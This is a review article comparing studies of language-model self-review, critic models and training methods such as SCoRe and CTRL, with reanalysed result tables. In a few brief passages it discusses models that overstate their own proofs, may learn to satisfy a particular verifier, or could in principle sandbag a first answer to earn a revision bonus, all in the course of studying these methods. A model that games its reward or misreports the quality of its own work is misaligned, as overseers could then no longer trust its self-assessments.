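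## Models that review their own work

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether self-review improves a model's answers.

### GPT-4 and the answer key

Much of the doubt about self-review goes back to experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics questions, telling it to find problems with each of its answers and then answer again. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one review and 178 after two.

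In another test, GPT-4 improved from 191 correct answers to 195. The researchers checked each answer against the answer key and ended the loop as soon as one was right. GPT-4 therefore revised only its nine wrong answers, fixing four, and couldn't spoil a right one. This isn't self-review, because the researchers used the key to find the errors, and a user who has the key doesn't need the model's answer. Earlier papers had presented gains from this set-up as self-correction.

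The answer key reveals even more on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5's score on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key. Each question has five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and tries two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%. Without the key, its score fell to 38.1% after one review.

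The instruction to find problems probably caused some of the harm, since it implies that the answer has problems. In one question, Christina invites 16 people to a party, expects a quarter of them not to come, and buys gift bags at $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the quarter twice and answered $18, and the review led it to the correct $24. In another, about the cost of 30 days of yogurt, its first calculation was correct, but the same instruction led it to report a mistake. The wording also affected GPT-4 Turbo, which lost seven of 200 mathematics questions when asked to find serious problems with the answer, and only one when asked to verify whether the answer was correct.

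A vague first prompt can also make revision look useful. In Self-Refine's constrained generation task, the drafting prompt didn't clearly require the model to use all of the 20 to 30 given concepts. Only the feedback made this requirement clear, and it raised coverage to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single draft from GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

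Their equal-compute comparison tested debate, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. With nine answers per problem, debate scored 83.0% and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%. They didn't compare GPT-4's self-review with a vote, so the evidence against self-review at equal compute comes from later work, such as Mirzaei's tests of small models.

### Gains in 2026

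Recent models do better. Stav and colleagues tested five of them on seven tasks with one round of self-review. Scores rose in 31 of the 35 model-task combinations, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant.

The table covers three of the tasks. The SAT puzzles are logic problems like the 3-SAT example earlier. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and the table includes only those without answer options. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions, and the table includes only the multiple-choice ones. The wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong columns show changed answers as shares of all items. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares, and the break-even baseline is c/(c + γ), as before.

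| Task | Model | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correction rate | Damage rate | Break-even baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 58% | 0.7% | 99% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
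| | Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH | Mistral Large | 17.0% → 25.7% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% → 43.4% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% → 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 14% | 24% | 37% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% → 47.0% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 22% | 7% | 76% |
| | Gemini Pro | 80.9% → 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
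| HLE | Mistral Large | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 10% | 63% | 14% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% | 19% | 52% | 26% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 17% | 63% | 22% |
| | Gemini Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 16% | 27% | 37% |

The SAT gains are solid. A model can check an assignment one condition at a time, and the models almost never abandoned a correct one. At these rates, self-review would help nearly any generator.

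The HLE gains are much less impressive. Claude Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. An accuracy of 11% is close to what guessing might achieve on such questions, so revision may have mostly replaced one guess with another. Only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly on HLE.

The other tasks were BBEH's multiple-choice questions and three word games. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to a group of target words, Claude Haiku replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell. On BBEH, the models gained more on problem types that two judge models had rated easier to verify (rank correlation of 0.65).

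Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-review with voting. They also used the name "Gemini Pro" for two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT, BBEH and Codenames, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other tasks, so the "Gemini Pro" scores don't show how one model's performance varies across tasks.

### Losses in 2026

Zhang found a much more even split across 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Accuracy on the causal questions changed by large amounts, with one Qwen coding model rising from 56% to 84% and a smaller one falling from 82% to 40%.

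Some of these results reflect the test setup more than self-review. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the suspiciously low mathematics baseline noted earlier, reached only 43% even after its large gain. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), it scores 86.2% on the same problems without any revision. One possible cause of the low scores is a tight output limit. The two models whose records Zhang checked in detail had limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens, and the model with 1,024 reached its limit on about half of its first attempts. A second pass can then raise the score simply by giving the model another chance to finish.

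The other checked model, OLMo-3-7B, got 533 problems right both before and after revision. It was instructed to keep an answer unless it could name a definite contradiction. It explicitly kept 869 answers, and the program kept another 432 by default, so no usable answer changed.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether seeing a wrong draft makes a problem harder to solve. They gave models a wrong draft and told them to check it step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution. They then compared the results with attempts made from scratch on the same problems. The drafts came from strong open models, sometimes the tested model itself, and the problems were ones that those models solved only some of the time.

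| Model | AIME 2025: fresh → with a wrong draft | HMMT 2025: fresh → with a wrong draft | Game of 24: fresh → with a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% → 90% | 99% → 99% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% → 82% | 91% → 85% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% → 55% | 61% → 49% | 77% → 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% → 31% | 50% → 37% | 78% → 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% → 19% | 59% → 21% | 78% → 42% |

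The tests used only 13 problems from AIME and 21 from HMMT, another mathematics competition, so the small drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (both since superseded) may be noise. The drops for the open models are too large and too consistent to be noise.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The similarity of two solutions can be measured by drawing each as a tree of operations and counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without seeing it. The models kept parts of the draft's structure but didn't copy its answer.

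Even when told that the draft was wrong, the models still did worse on most tasks than with no draft. When GPT-OSS-20B itself correctly judged a draft wrong, it still scored well below its accuracy without a draft, though two Nemotron models largely recovered. Perfect error detection is therefore not enough for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, and it is better to discard a bad draft than to revise it. Aletheia does this when it sends a critically flawed solution back to the Generator.

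Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after rejecting a draft. When the model was shown a wrong draft, the training raised its accuracy on ten AIME 2024 problems from 18% to 41%, compared with 52% for fresh attempts. On three other sets, accuracy rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

In the final experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly reviewed its own work, starting from its first answer, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy declined over the rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote over fresh attempts steadily improved.

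### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what to compare self-review with. Stav and colleagues compare the revised answer with the first one, while the main test in *Contextual Drag* compares it with a fresh attempt. In that test, GPT-OSS-20B corrected 19% of the wrong AIME 2025 drafts, which improves on the drafts but falls short of the 52% it could have got right by starting again. The test used only wrong drafts, so it measures the correction rate but not how often revision makes a right answer wrong.

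However, GPT-OSS-20B's decline over repeated rounds and the losses in Zhang's tests do conflict with the other results. Differences in starting accuracy and in how easy the answers are to check explain most of this conflict.

GPT-4 started at 95.5% in 2023, with 21 right answers for every wrong one. Four of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested started below 40% on BBEH and below 17% on HLE, so revision had relatively few right answers to spoil. On BBEH, the rates at which Flash Lite fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones raised its accuracy by five points from a baseline of 38%. From a baseline of 60%, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by more than five points. This comparison shows how much the gain depends on the starting point, though it isn't a forecast, because Flash Lite's rates would probably be better on easier questions.

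Gemini Pro improved on SAT even from a baseline of 97%, so starting accuracy can't explain the SAT results. SAT offers a procedure for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yes/no reading questions offer almost none, because the model can only reread the passage. With two options, changing an answer always either corrects a wrong one or spoils a right one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model in Zhang's tests changed its wrong answers 6.4 times as often as its right ones, but this wasn't enough to raise its accuracy because, at its baseline of 89%, it had about eight right answers for every wrong one.

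How easily a model can check its answer seems to matter more than the answer's format. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in open and multiple-choice form, with up to five rounds of self-review. Open answers improved in the first round or two and then levelled off or got worse, while multiple-choice answers changed little. But GPT-3.5 lost half its score on multiple-choice questions in 2023, so a model can still abandon correct answers from a fixed set of options when the prompt presumes they are wrong.

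Newer models are also part of the explanation, but a recent model can still have a high damage rate. On BBEH's open questions, Gemini Pro changed only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, while Claude Haiku and Flash Lite, which are also recent, did so with about a quarter of theirs.

Because the results vary so much, Zhang tried deciding case by case whether to revise. A small classifier, or "gate", used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to predict whether revision would help. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% with its first answers, 72% when it revised everything, and 86% with the gate. On the causal questions, the Qwen coding model could have risen to 84%, but the gate blocked every useful revision and left it at 56%. Zhang could not confirm that all the gates had been tested on examples separate from their training data, so the gains may be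 overstated.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

In Li's tests on school mathematics, GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its own errors in one attempt and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29%, while DeepSeek, which was much more accurate than either, fixed 17%. Li's explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", is that strong models have few careless slips left to fix. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest of DeepSeek's errors came from faulty logic or misreading the problem, which a model is less likely to correct when it reviews its work.

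The idea is plausible, but the sample is too small to support it. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five. Three more corrections would have put it level with GPT-3.5, and a gap this size would arise by chance about one time in four. After up to three rounds, DeepSeek had corrected 20% of its errors and GPT-3.5 had corrected 68%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. That result is good evidence that DeepSeek's errors were more persistent, but not that they were deeper.

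The evidence about types of error is even weaker. DeepSeek's split of 44%, 33% and 22% cannot come from 30 errors but fits nine, of which two would be calculation mistakes. The other two models' percentages fit their full sets of errors, but also fit just eight errors each. Each model also classified its own errors, although Claude recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong.

Claude's results are also a problem for the hypothesis. Calculation mistakes made up 37% of its errors, compared with 62% of GPT-3.5's, yet Claude corrected slightly more of its errors. A direct test would compare correction rates for each type of error within one model, but Li doesn't report those rates.

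Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. If the key were wrong on five of the 500 problems, those five would make up a sixth of DeepSeek's apparent errors but only 3% of GPT-3.5's, and good reasoning would not remove them.

Stronger models don't always correct a smaller share of their errors. On the SAT puzzles, Mistral Large had the lowest baseline accuracy and the lowest correction rate, and Gemini Pro had the highest of both. On BBEH's open questions, Gemini Pro did correct the smallest share of its errors, as Li would predict. A strong model's remaining errors may be hard to fix on tasks where checking is hard, but this doesn't seem to be true of strong models in general.

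Li also had each model locate its mistake and then used that location as a hint. The correction rate fell from 27% to 16% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight, contrary to Li's conclusion that hints hurt every model. For GPT-3.5 and Claude, a wrong location may have been worse than no hint.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can train a model to revise well instead of looking for the right prompt. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good revisions, mostly fails. They proposed a method called SCoRe that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5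 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, with changes as shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitate the model's own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitate pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
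| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful revisions has no examples of answers it should keep, so it still changes some right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged fixes this, but in one case the model then stopped correcting anything.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes. As the model trains, it starts to make different mistakes, and in their tests it got better at fixing the old ones but worse at fixing the new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model always practises on its current answers. Second, a model can do equally well in training by giving its best first answer and then repeating it. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also picked up this habit.

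SCoRe discourages the habit in two stages. In the first, the model earns its reward for the second answer only, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. To score well, it has to learn to improve on them. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second earns a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer earns a total of 3, staying right earns 2, staying wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer earns −1. In principle the model could profit by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that it did, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

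In one example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) when divided by 7. The model reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder of 8 divided by 7, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which gave the correct remainder of 3.

In mathematics, SCoRe helped mainly by reducing the number of right answers the model spoiled, which fell from 79 to 7. The number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29. The damage rate fell from 30% to 2% and the correction rate rose from 10% to 14.5%, which raised the break-even baseline from 24% to 86%. On programming problems, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the gain came mostly from more corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems, while damage fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

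The benefit over ordinary training is smaller than it appears in the table. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve only a single answer, the model got 61.8% right at the first attempt. SCoRe reached 64.4% with its second answer, only 2.6 points higher. Revision was still a good use of computation. With 32 answers per problem, voting over fresh attempts gained 7.4 points, while voting over 16 attempts, each revised once, gained 10.5. This is one of the few results in which self-review beats voting with the same number of answers, and the model was trained for self-review. The training and tests covered only one round of revision.

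Later methods have the model correct its reasoning within a single answer. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, seven small models first learned to prefer correct steps to faulty ones, and then learned to flag and replace a faulty step before going on. Both stages together raised average scores on four benchmarks by 1.0 to 5.4 points, but most of the largest gain came from the first stage. The second stage added 0.4 to 2.3 points.

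Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to be honest about its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to declare a proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws in it. During training, the model wrote a proof and then an assessment with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A trained verifier scored the proof (s) and judged whether the problems named in the assessment were real (m). If the model gave itself a score of s′, its reward was

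0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

provided that it kept to the required format. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns nothing. If the model admits the flaws and describes them accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof earns 0.76 if the model wrongly calls it worthless, and 1 if it recognises that the proof is sound. The model therefore has a reason to look for errors, and a stronger reason to fix them before it finishes.

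### Models that check before they answer

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, and they often check their own work as they do. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much these checks achieve. They took 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, found every point where the model reached an answer, and compared each answer with the next.

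When the models checked their answers, more than 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more often on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures don't include faulty steps that a model catches before it reaches any answer.

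Training a model on solutions that keep checking after reaching the right answer mainly improves its first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off after the right answer had appeared between one and six times, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model to revise its answers, which makes its responses very long, and then trains it to produce the improved answers on the first attempt.

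Reasoning models are harder to improve with an outer loop of self-review because their first drafts are better, and the same model has usually already checked its work at least once without correcting the remaining errors. Gemini Pro's small gains on BBEH and HLE are consistent with this, as is the fall in DeepSeek-R1's average score after a round of Self-Refine.

An outer loop can still give the model more tokens to work with. DeepSeekMath-V2 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one attempt, and on olympiad problems it often reached that limit with a proof that its own assessment identified as flawed. Shao and colleagues put the proof and the assessment in a new prompt and let the model continue, for up to eight attempts in all. Average proof scores on 31 olympiad-level problems rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. They scored the proofs with the same verifier they had used to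 train the model, so the model may have learned to satisfy that verifier in particular.

In a larger experiment graded by human experts, a single model wrote an initial 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Self-review can work at a high level with this much computation and a model trained to judge its own proofs, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of revising proofs from that of choosing among many candidates.

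## Critics weaker or stronger than the generator, and critics trained for the task

Experiments that varied one role at a time found that replacing a small critic with a large one changes the final draft only a little. A small critic might therefore be good enough even for a stronger generator, and training a critic might help more than enlarging it, two ideas that researchers have tested.

### A weak critic for a strong generator

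Jin, Li and colleagues argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) that a critic doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. It can point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking and leave the rest to the stronger model, as long as its comment isn't misleading.

The experiments used two pairs of models. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. In each chain, the strong model wrote an answer, the weak model criticised it, and the strong model revised it. The table compares pass@k for k separate chains with pass@k for k fresh attempts by the strong model.

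For the Phi-4 pair, Jin and colleagues also chose one critique per question and gave it to all k drafts. Where such chains existed, they took the "best" critique from a chain in which revision had corrected a wrong answer, and the "worst" from one in which revision had made a correct answer wrong.

| Task | Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Fresh attempts | 50.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
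| | Each draft's own critique | 52.0% | 66.7% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| | Best critique | 51.5% | 66.2% | 80.3% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| | Random critique | 52.0% | 61.6% | 72.2% | 82.8% | 87.4% |
| | Worst critique | 51.5% | 61.1% | 68.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | Fresh attempts | 61.6% | 68.0% | 72.3% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| | Each draft's own critique | 72.1% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| | Best critique | 73.8% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
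| | Random critique | 71.3% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| | Worst critique | 68.3% | 76.2% | 81.6% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| AIME | Fresh attempts | 71.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| | Each draft's own critique | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Most of the weak critic's apparent advantage on the three tasks disappears when the loop and fresh attempts are compared at equal numbers of calls to the strong model. Each chain calls the strong model twice, so even ignoring the weak critic's compute, the loop's score in any column should be compared with the score for fresh attempts one column to the right. On AIME, fresh attempts then score higher in three comparisons and tie in the other. On GPQA, they score higher at two, four and eight calls to the strong model, and the loop scores higher only at sixteen, by 86.4% to 83.8%. On IFEval, the loop scores higher in every comparison.

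Pass@k is also useful only when someone can pick out the right answer, and a user with 16 different answers to a science question usually can't. It is especially misleading on four-option questions, where random guessing would give a pass@16 of 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%, which is better than any method in the table. A critique that just makes the model change its answer adds variety, which can raise pass@k without making any single answer more reliable. For a user who gets one answer, the gain was about three questions out of 198 on GPQA and two problems out of 60 on AIME.

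On IFEval, by contrast, the gain for a single answer was more than ten points, which is too large to dismiss. But a random critique, usually of another draft, did nearly as well as a draft's own critique, so much of the benefit may come from having the strong model reread the instructions. Jin and colleagues didn't test a second pass without a critique, which would have settled this.

Comparing the best and worst critiques supports the paper's claim that critique quality matters. With four chains on GPQA, the strong model scored 6.5 points below fresh attempts when given the worst critiques and 5.6 points above them when given the best. However, choosing the best critique requires the answer key, and a critique that happens to name the right option would help every draft that received it. With only one chain (k = 1), there is only one critique to choose, so all conditions should give the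 same score, but on IFEval they range from 68.3% to 73.8%. The critiques probably came from a larger pool than the paper describes.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker critic without relying on pass@k. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to criticise programs by GPT-4o, and scored only the final program. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, GPT-4o solved 20.6% alone and Qwen2.5-Coder 7.9%. With Qwen's critiques, GPT-4o solved 20.2% after one round and 19.5% after five. One round raised its score on LiveCodeBench from 32.3% to 35.4% and lowered it on the easier MBPP+ from 77.7% to 76.7%. On average, the untrained weak critic made almost no difference.

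### A strong critic for a weaker generator

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early case for strong critics in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* In their loop, a model writes several programs and a computer runs them against tests. If none passes, a model explains why each program failed, and the original model uses the explanations to write repairs.

With n first programs and m repairs of each, the loop writes up to n + nm programs, so they compared it with sampling that many fresh ones. Pass@k is a realistic measure here because the tests can be used to identify a working program. On the APPS benchmark, GPT-4's pass rate with repair was 1.05 times its rate with fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 0.97 times when it wrote two and repaired each ten times. A varied set of first drafts helped more than repeated repair, presumably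 because one of them was more likely to be close to correct.

When a stronger model explained the failures (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for Code Llama, GPT-4 for GPT-3.5), the loop beat both self-repair and fresh attempts at every budget. In a small study, replacing GPT-4's own explanations with those of human programmers raised the share of its repairs that passed from 33.3% to 52.6%. Olausson and colleagues concluded that models' feedback on their own code was limiting repair.

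This is good evidence that a strong critic helps a weak programmer, but it doesn't show that the pairing is the best use of the strong model. The budget is measured in programs, so GPT-4's explanations don't count toward it, and the fresh attempts come from the weaker model. The pairing still needs to be compared with GPT-4 writing the program itself.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the critic had a much larger effect than in the later size comparisons. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote and revised the solutions, and different models criticised them. The researchers trained the last two critics in the table.

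| Critic | School mathematics: accuracy | Errors corrected | Competition mathematics: accuracy | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | – | 17.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.4% | 13.3% | 25.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 59.7% | 40.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained 8B | 63.3% | 31.0% | 24.3% | 16.2% |
| Trained 70B | 76.9% | 55.3% | 33.9% | 23.9% |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the critic added 21 points on school mathematics. One of the paper's examples, a problem that involves counting the positive whole numbers x for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20, suggests why. The generator rewrote the condition as (x + 2)² < 16 and answered 5. The critic corrected the 16 to 20, but it also gave the final answer, 2. A strong critic can solve the problem itself and give the reviser an answer to copy. But GPT-4 solved about 93% of such school problems alone in the Self-Refine tests, so letting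 the critic answer directly would probably have worked better than having it advise the Llama model.

Newer pairings gave similar results. When GPT-4o criticised Qwen2.5-Coder's programs, Qwen's CodeContests score rose from 7.9% to 10.7%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to GPT-4o's own score of 20.6%. Five rounds of criticism raised it only to 12.5%. On the easier MBPP+, where the two models are equally good, five rounds lowered Qwen's score from 77.8% to 74.6%.

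Xie and colleagues also tried every combination of 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen coders as generator and critic, with test results available to the critic. Their figures don't support their conclusion that critics less capable than their generators usually do harm. Relative to the first draft, the CodeContests score changed by −9%, 0% and +30% in the three pairings with a smaller critic, and by +22%, −11% and +9% in the three with a larger one. The percentages fit baselines of only 9 to 11 solved problems, so most of these changes amount to one to three problems. The largest gain, 50%, came from pairing the 32-billion-parameter critic with a generator of the same size.

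### Learning to criticise by imitation

There is no answer key for critiques, so the simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate critiques written by a stronger model. Xi and colleagues collected 76,321 critiques from GPT-4o for this purpose. When a solution was faulty, they also gave GPT-4o a correct one, and in some cases the location and nature of a mistake they had planted. They kept a critique only if more than three of ten revisions based on it were correct.

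The resulting 8-billion-parameter critic beat GPT-3.5 on school mathematics but not on competition problems. The Llama model did nearly as well without a separate critic when it was trained to correct itself on the same examples with the critiques removed. It scored 60.1% on school mathematics and 24.2% on competition problems, compared with 63.3% and 24.3% with the critic. The critic helped more when combined with voting. Xi and colleagues report gains of 12.4 points on school mathematics and 14.8 on competition problems over a vote among fresh answers with the same sampling budget. Some of that gain came from what the critic had learned from GPT-4o, which wasn't available when generating the fresh answers.

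In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train a model to score an answer against criteria written for it, explain the score, and suggest and make a change. The revisions improved 73% of answers and made about 7% worse. GPT-5 both produced the training examples and judged the revisions, so a model trained to imitate it may have had an advantage.

Training a critic to imitate good comments doesn't teach it how a particular reviser will use them. The methods below instead reward critiques for their effects on the revision.

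### Separating critique from discrimination

Before training a critic, Xie and colleagues simulated how much one could help. They separated the ability to guide a revision from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). In the simulation, a generator starts at 10% accuracy, a critic guides repeated revisions, and a verifier picks an answer from all the attempts.

The weak critic has a correction rate c of 15% and a damage rate γ of 30%, and the strong critic has rates of 30% and 10%. Without a critic, each attempt is a new sample with a 10% chance of being right. The weak verifier accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the strong verifier accepts 70% and 20%. The limit c/(c + γ) and the earlier filtering formula give the accuracy each combination approaches after many rounds, if the verifier picks at random from the answers it accepts.

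| | Accuracy before selection | With the weak verifier | With the strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| Weak critic | 33% | 50% | 64% |
| Strong critic | 75% | 86% | 91% |

In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, a strong critic with a weak verifier reaches 86%, while a strong verifier without a critic reaches 28%. They conclude that good critiques can make up for a weak verifier, but this result follows from the rates they chose. Their simulated strong critic fixes 30% of wrong answers in every round, whereas real correction rates tend to fall from round to round. The critic they later trained fixed about 5% of wrong programs in its first round.

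### Rewarding a critique for the program it leads to

Xie and colleagues trained a critic with a method they called CTRL. The critic started as a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, and another copy, which stayed fixed during training, wrote and revised the programs. The critic received a reward of 1 if the program revised in response to its critique passed all the tests, and 0 otherwise.

Training had two stages. The critic first wrote critiques with the test results in view and then learned to produce the same critiques without them. Reinforcement learning followed. For each draft the critic wrote a group of eight critiques, and the generator revised the draft once with each. The training signal for critique i is

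Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where Rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight critiques lead to a working program, μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so those two score about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. A draft teaches the critic nothing if all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, so the method concentrates on cases where the critique makes a difference.

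The table shows the effect of one round on CodeContests, where Qwen2.5-Coder starts at 7.9%. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares of changed programs.

| Critic | Accuracy after one round | Correction rate | Damage rate | Break-even baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% | 10% |
| After imitation only | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% | 9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% | 32% |
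| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more errors than the trained critic's, but the trained critic did better overall because its critiques broke less than half as many working programs. Its lead grew over five rounds, when it scored 16.2% against GPT-4o's 12.5%. Training by imitation alone made the critic better at classifying programs as right or wrong, but its critiques broke more working programs than before that training.

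The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, which is much better at programming than the model the critic was built from. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round of critique and 25.5% after five, while five rounds of self-review left it at 20.6%. This is better evidence that weak critics can help than the results of Jin and colleagues, because it concerns a single final program. But the benefit was mostly limited to CodeContests, where it amounts to about eight of 165 problems. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained Qwen critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did. These results also compare critics with each other, not with fresh attempts using the same compute.

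One of the paper's sample critiques shows that useful advice can include a wrong diagnosis. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft added the counts for the two conditions, so it counted twice any substring that met both. For the string "10" with k = 1, it would return 6 instead of 3. The critique mentioned the overlap but also wrongly claimed that the draft looked only at runs of 0s and 1s. Its recommended fix, checking every substring with nested loops, gives the right count but is slow on long strings. Subtracting the overlap would have kept the draft's faster method.

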